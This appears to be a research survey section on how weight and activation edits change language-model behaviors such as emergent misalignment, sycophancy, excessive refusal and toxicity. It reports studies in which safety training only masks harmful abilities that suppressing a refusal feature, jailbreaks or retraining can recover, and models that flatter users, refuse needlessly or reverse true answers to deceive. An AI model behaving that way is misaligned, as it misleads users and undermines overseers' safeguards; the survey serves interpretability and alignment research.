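A trained adapter doesn't necessarily shift activations along the steering vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an earlier comparison between a rank-one adapter's output direction and the average difference between misaligned and aligned activations. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Removing the average-difference direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%.

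Yet removing the misaligned direction from the activations at every layer of one misaligned model reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The adapter most likely writes something else, which later layers convert into that direction. Steer2Edit and ROSI write only along their steering vectors, so they would never produce an edit like this one.

A few attention heads also seem to cause much of the emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. In each version, they replaced the output of the five most important heads with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one, with no loss of coherence. Three of the five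 heads were in the same positions in all three versions. The remaining misalignment, which was largest in the medical version, must come from elsewhere in the model.

Rao and colleagues also show how easily such training results can mislead. After they retrained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, it seemed almost immune to being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model a second time.

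### Adding and subtracting a personality

In weight arithmetic, a researcher fine-tunes a model to show some trait, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. This gives a change for every weight, and the researcher can scale these changes and add them to another model built on the same base. The method does not require a key or a site.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, did this for high and low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, using 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten versions. With θ for the base model's weights and θ<sub>p</sub> for the weights after training on trait *p*, the edited model is

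$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_p - \theta)$$

Each edited Llama 3.1 8B model answered questions from a personality questionnaire, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The scores had correlations above 0.9 with α and continued to shift when α went beyond 1. Agreeableness scores, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Performance on an instruction-following test stayed stable.

The changes also carried over to related models. The extraversion score of a Llama model adapted to Korean rose from 3.15 to 4.44, although all the training dialogues were in English. The responses of a model trained to play Beethoven changed from admitting shyness to denying it after the researchers added the vector for high extraversion.

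Subtraction worked less well. If a vector contained only its trait, subtracting the low-extraversion vector should make a model more extraverted. The table shows the average questionnaire scores.

| Change to the weights | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Add "high" vector | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
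| Add "low" vector | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Subtract "high" vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Subtract "low" vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Sun, Baek and Kim write that subtracting a "low" vector raised the score, but all five scores in their table are below the base model's. The edited models also began to say that they had no feelings because they were AIs. The ten vectors all overlap, probably because each one also makes the model chat like a person with feelings, and subtracting any of them removes some of that. Subtracting the "low" version of a trait from the "high" version should cancel what they share, much as a steering vector does, but the researchers didn't test this.

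Combining traits was harder for the same reason. With all five vectors added together, the correlation between the intended and measured traits fell to about 0.58. Randomly dropping some of the changes and enlarging the rest raised it to 0.65, but describing the personality in the prompt gave 0.83. As with PALETTE, the evidence is about how the models talk, not how they make decisions.

Some researchers have targeted sycophancy by changing only a small set of selected weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a model's internal features, uses it to score MLP neurons, and fine-tunes only the highest-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues used 512 sycophantic replies per model to choose weights, then set those weights to zero instead of fine-tuning them.

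### Changing the last step and leaving the weights alone

HeadEdit leaves all stored weights unchanged. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model's final hidden state often contains information about the right behavior even when its output is wrong, so they intervene just before the unembedding matrix, *W*<sub>U</sub>, which turns that state into a score for every token.

The method needs pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts. The researchers take the difference between the final-layer states for each pair and find the few directions in which these differences vary the most. They subtract the average difference first, so these directions aren't the usual steering vector. With the directions as the columns of *V*, the new token scores are

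$$z' = W_U(I - \alpha VV^T)h$$

A value of α between 0 and 1 weakens the part of the hidden state *h* that lies along these directions, a value of 1 removes it, and a higher value reverses it. The best value is chosen using validation data.

The formula is the same as for a low-rank edit to *W*<sub>U</sub>, but the method applies it only at chosen positions, such as the end of the prompt, which a permanent weight change couldn't do. In this method, the behavior's directions are the key and the unembedding matrix determines the output, whereas Steer2Edit uses the behavior's direction as the output and gets its key from the component.

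He and colleagues tested the method on unnecessary tool use, excessive refusal and sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for the first two and the percentage of replies that resisted a user's false claim for the third, before and after the intervention.

| Model | Tool use | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 → 66.1 | 60.6 → 71.6 | 37.8 → 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 → 54.9 | 65.7 → 70.3 | 25.9 → 31.5 |
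| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2 → 67.0 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 48.2 → 51.8 |

He and colleagues report no systematic loss of general ability. Results improved in every setting, but the gains are modest, and Gemma still accepted more than two-thirds of the false claims. In seven of the nine settings, HeadEdit was the most accurate of the five methods that adjust activations or token scores.

The tool and refusal scores also measure selectivity, because a model loses points if it stops using tools it needs or starts answering unsafe requests. One rival method cut Llama's unnecessary tool calls from 100% to 5.8%, but its overall accuracy on tool decisions fell from 63.2% to 41.1%. The sycophancy test doesn't measure selectivity, because the user is wrong in every example and a model that ignored all corrections would get a perfect score.

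## What the results imply about how behaviors are stored

Researchers have changed models' refusal behavior by editing MLP layers, attention heads and sometimes every layer at once. These results are hard to interpret without some idea of what the edits act on. Four accounts of how a model stores a behavior lead to different predictions about which edits should work.

### Four accounts and their predictions

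Locate-and-edit methods treat a fact as a key-value pair stored in an MLP layer, and a model might store a behavior the same way. The key would represent something like "this request is harmful", and the value would trigger a refusal. Someone who found the right layer and key could then edit that one pair to change the behavior on every prompt with a similar key.

A behavior could instead depend on a shared direction in the residual stream. Many attention heads and MLP layers would each add a little along this direction, and later layers would respond to the total. Rewriting one of these components would have little effect on the behavior, but an edit at almost any layer could work if it changed the total enough.

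The model might also have learned both to answer a harmful request and to refuse it, with an internal signal that works like a switch between the two. A small edit could flip the switch to refusal without harming other skills. But the model would still be able to answer harmful requests, so a jailbreak or a little retraining could make it do so again.

Finally, what people call one behavior might be a collection of separate habits, each tied to a context. The mechanism that makes a model give in when a user disputes its arithmetic could be unrelated to the one that makes it praise bad poems. If so, an edit would fix the behavior only in the context it targeted.

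These accounts can overlap. For example, a shared direction could carry the switch's signal, and several separate habits could write to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it always adds the same vector and the context determines only how much. A neuron is therefore both a small key-value entry and a contributor to a direction, and the entry and direction accounts differ mainly over how many neurons supply the signal.

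### How the accounts fit the editing results

The results so far fit worst with the idea that models store behaviors as entries, like facts. AlphaEdit barely changed refusal when it used harmful prompts as keys. Attention heads, which ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't edit, carry a user's opinion to a sycophantic answer. DELMAN produced refusals by linking words such as "bomb" to an apology, but it added those entries, so this doesn't show that the model's original refusals came from similar ones.

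A shared direction describes refusal better. Researchers have tied refusal to one or a few directions in the residual stream, and ROSI increased refusal by strengthening one direction in every matrix that writes to that stream. A shared direction describes sycophancy less well. In Gemma 2, removing the directions specific to each form of sycophancy had little effect at the layer where the forms were furthest apart.

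If models store behaviors as separate habits, that would explain why DINM's weight change worked much better on the prompts used for the edit than on new ones, but not why training on risky financial advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

Most of these experiments can't test the switch account because they measure whether the behavior changed but not whether the old ability survived. Studies of how training reduces toxic language have examined that question more directly.

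### Toxic neurons before and after training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model, GPT-2 Medium, before and after training against toxic language. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation in a pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers prepared 24,576 pairs, each with one toxic continuation.

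To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's last-layer activations and picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's direction. In this study, each neuron has its own key, the input pattern it responds to.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights. All the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. The toxic neurons were less active because the residual stream had shifted away from the patterns that activate them.

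The useful shift, *d*, came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of them were inactive on these prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. For example, if training moves an inactive neuron's output vector by −0.1*d* and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.01*d*. A hundred such neurons would produce the whole shift, even though each changed only slightly.

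Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect of the training by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, as one would expect under the switch account. Wang and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for developing DINM.

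### From a few neurons to a shared direction

The reversal is weak evidence about where the toxicity originally came from. Multiplying a key by ten is a drastic change that could produce toxic text even if the neuron had contributed little to toxicity before.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much toxic neurons contributed to the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They set selected neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO. If lower activation of the toxic neurons explained the drop, changing only those neurons should have reproduced most of it. The table shows the toxicity scores.

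| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All neurons that became less toxic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama, the researchers also changed all of the roughly 61,000 active neurons that promoted toxicity and whose activation had decreased, but the toxicity score fell only to 0.488.

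Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction. The small effect of the toxic neurons is more informative than the last column, which covers only neurons that contributed less after DPO. It is unsurprising that changing those neurons reproduces most of DPO's effect or exceeds it.

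Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, raising those whose output pointed away from toxicity and lowering those whose output pointed toward it. In Llama, this gave the same toxicity score as DPO, but a measure of text quality fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. They also got a usable toxicity direction from the embeddings of ten words, five vulgar and five friendly, such as "hello" and "peace". With that direction, Llama's toxicity score was 0.318.

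These results point to a shared direction rather than the few toxic neurons in Lee and colleagues' account. That account's main conclusion still holds, since the ability to write toxic text seems to survive. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as thinly masked.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of preference training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six algorithms across three model architectures and reports that DPO and ORPO often made the model's representations of preferred and rejected answers harder to separate. KTO and GRPO tended to make them easier to separate, and PPO and SimPO left them largely unchanged.

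Toxic language is also an unusually easy case, because a model can avoid much of it by making certain words less likely. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as approximately adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden state *h*:

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^*$$

According to the paper, a fixed direction can't represent arbitrary behavior that depends on context. Adding *d*\* just before the output matrix changes each token's logit by the same amount in every prompt. That might be enough to reduce swearing, but not to make a model yield only to valid objections.

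### Abilities that survive a refusal

A study of refusal provides more direct evidence of a switch. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

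The researchers looked for the cause among the model's features, which are directions that correspond to recognizable concepts. Interactions between features for harm and refusal made some attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, so the model could still produce most of the answers.

The score of 48.1% is close to chance, so the refusal signal may prevent the model from accessing the right answer rather than make it deliberately choose the wrong one. But a model that answered honestly half the time and falsely otherwise would get about the same score. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and the results cover only one model and one very simple format.

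Shone and Dunlap report something similar for knowledge. They tested "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove hazardous cybersecurity information from a model, and found that most appeared to hide the information instead. They also compared fine-tuned models with the originals neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had.

A broader version of the switch account applies to the assistant's whole character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. If so, a small edit could change many behaviors by making a different character more likely. This would explain why training on a narrow set of harmful examples can have wide effects, but the proposal doesn't identify which weights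 select the character.

### Why training sometimes has narrow effects

Drawing on experience at Anthropic, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A disposition made up of separate habits would produce this pattern. If a single mechanism controlled the disposition, training in a few situations should often change it everywhere.

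The training material may also be responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough. Stories about AIs behaving admirably worked better, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Both improved results on alignment tests that looked nothing like them. If the model had learned only separate habits, the stories should have helped little.

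Chen and colleagues found further evidence that training can change a behavior across many contexts. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked on one failure at a time, so the results don't show whether deception and sycophancy have a common cause. But such broad improvements would be unlikely if models stored a separate habit for every context.

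The effect of training also depends on what a model has learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed, so the examples must have been compatible with more than one general rule. When training has a narrow effect, the model may have learned a narrow rule from the examples, even if it has a broader mechanism that the training didn't use.

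### What a failed edit can show

AlphaEdit's failure is only weak evidence that refusal is spread across the network, because a poor key, value, site or constraint could have made the edit fail even if the model stored refusal in a single layer. Suppose, for example, that the AlphaEdit test had a 90% chance of failing if refusal were spread out and an 80% chance if it were in a single layer. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should then raise the probability that refusal is spread out from 50% to just 53%.

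Researchers could learn more from the failure by running a control that uses the same method and layer to make the model refuse one specific harmful request. If that edit worked but the broader one didn't, a bad value vector or the wrong layer would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out a poorly chosen key vector before drawing conclusions about how the behavior is stored.

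### What a successful edit can show

A successful edit shows that the edited site can influence the behavior. Hase and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether edits work better where localization is stronger, whether the site is necessary for the behavior, or whether another site would work better. In Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiments, for example, random attention heads often worked as well as the selected ones.

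A behavior isn't necessarily simple just because a small edit can change it. One line in a system prompt can make a model lie in every answer, but the line doesn't contain the model's ability to lie. A rank-one edit can work similarly. At the edited layer, it adds only multiples of one vector, but later layers can respond to that vector in many different ways.

Researchers can infer from an edit's rank how little they had to add to what the model already contained, but not how many components carry out the behavior. Emergent misalignment is probably an example. A single rank-one adapter can be enough to cause it, but the misbehavior depends partly on attention heads elsewhere in the network.

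### The best account of each behavior

The evidence favors the view that a shared direction turns refusal on or off while the model keeps the underlying abilities. Edits along a direction change refusal in several models, jailbreaks recover answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, and Claude 3.5 Haiku regained most of its correct answers when researchers suppressed one feature. This conclusion is fairly firm for the chat models in these experiments. What triggers refusal is less certain, because recognizing harm and producing a refusal involve partly different components.

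Sycophancy looks more like a few mechanisms, each covering many contexts, than a separate habit for every topic. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise from nine datasets, including arithmetic, translations and facts about cities. The relationships between the three directions were much the same within each dataset as across all of them. But praise was distinct from agreement throughout, and different attention heads matter when a user states an opinion than when the user only asks "Are you sure?", which suggests more than one mechanism.

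It is reasonably well established that sycophancy involves more than one mechanism, but nobody knows how many. A simple switch also seems unlikely to control sycophantic agreement, because the weights that support it overlap with those that let a model accept good corrections.

Any conclusion about deception is tentative. When a prompt tells a model to lie, the model seems to work out the true answer and then reverse it, which is consistent with a switch that changes the model's answer but leaves its knowledge intact. Deception that a model begins without being told to could work differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues also leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception, although in both cases a model can give a false answer when it has the true one.

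### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Sycophantic agreement would be a good test case because the accounts make different predictions about it. Researchers could take a model that gives in to mistaken users about arithmetic, dates, medicine and code. The user should be right in half of the test conversations, so that a model can't succeed by rejecting every objection.

In the experiment, researchers would first weaken the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP layers during sycophantic answers, one component at a time. Next, they would compute a direction for sycophantic agreement using only the arithmetic examples and weaken it in every component. Finally, they would retrain the edited model on a few examples of giving in to users on arithmetic and check whether the behavior also returned in the other contexts. Because the first two steps only reduce existing contributions,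 they are less likely than an ordinary edit to work by adding a new signal that overrides the old one.

| Account | Weaken one component | Weaken the direction everywhere | Retrain on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value entries | A few MLP layers have a large effect in every context | Sycophancy falls in every context | Sycophancy returns slowly |
| Shared direction | Every component has a small effect | Sycophancy falls in every context | No clear prediction |
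| Switch over intact abilities | Large effect only for components that set the switch | Sycophancy falls in every context if the direction carries the switch's signal | Sycophancy returns quickly in every context |
| Separate habits | Effects differ from one context to another | Sycophancy falls mainly for sums | Sycophancy returns only for sums |

To judge what counts as a quick return, the researchers could measure how many examples the model needs to learn a new habit of similar complexity, such as giving in only to users who mention the weather. They should also weaken random directions by the same amount, to check whether any change of that size reduces sycophancy. They should try the procedure on refusal first, because if it failed to detect a shared direction there, a negative result for sycophancy would be weak evidence against one.
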